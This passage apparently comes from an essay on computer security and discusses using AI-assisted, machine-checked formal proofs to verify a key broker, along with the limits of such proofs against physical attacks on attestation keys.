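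Formal verification could help more than faster patching, because a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone has tested. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts a long time to write. AI can do some of this work, and a small proof-checking program can confirm the result, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. A key broker is a good candidate because it does one fairly simple job and rarely has to change.

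A proof might show, for example, that the broker never releases a key without a valid signature and an approved measurement. The proof would still depend on the specification being right and the chip keeping its attestation key secret.

Neither proofs nor patches protect that key from the physical attacks described earlier, so the risk from these attacks should be estimated separately. Skill at finding software flaws doesn't let an agent carry out these attacks alone. But AI might help a human attacker design better equipment, while the defender has to wait for a new generation of chips.
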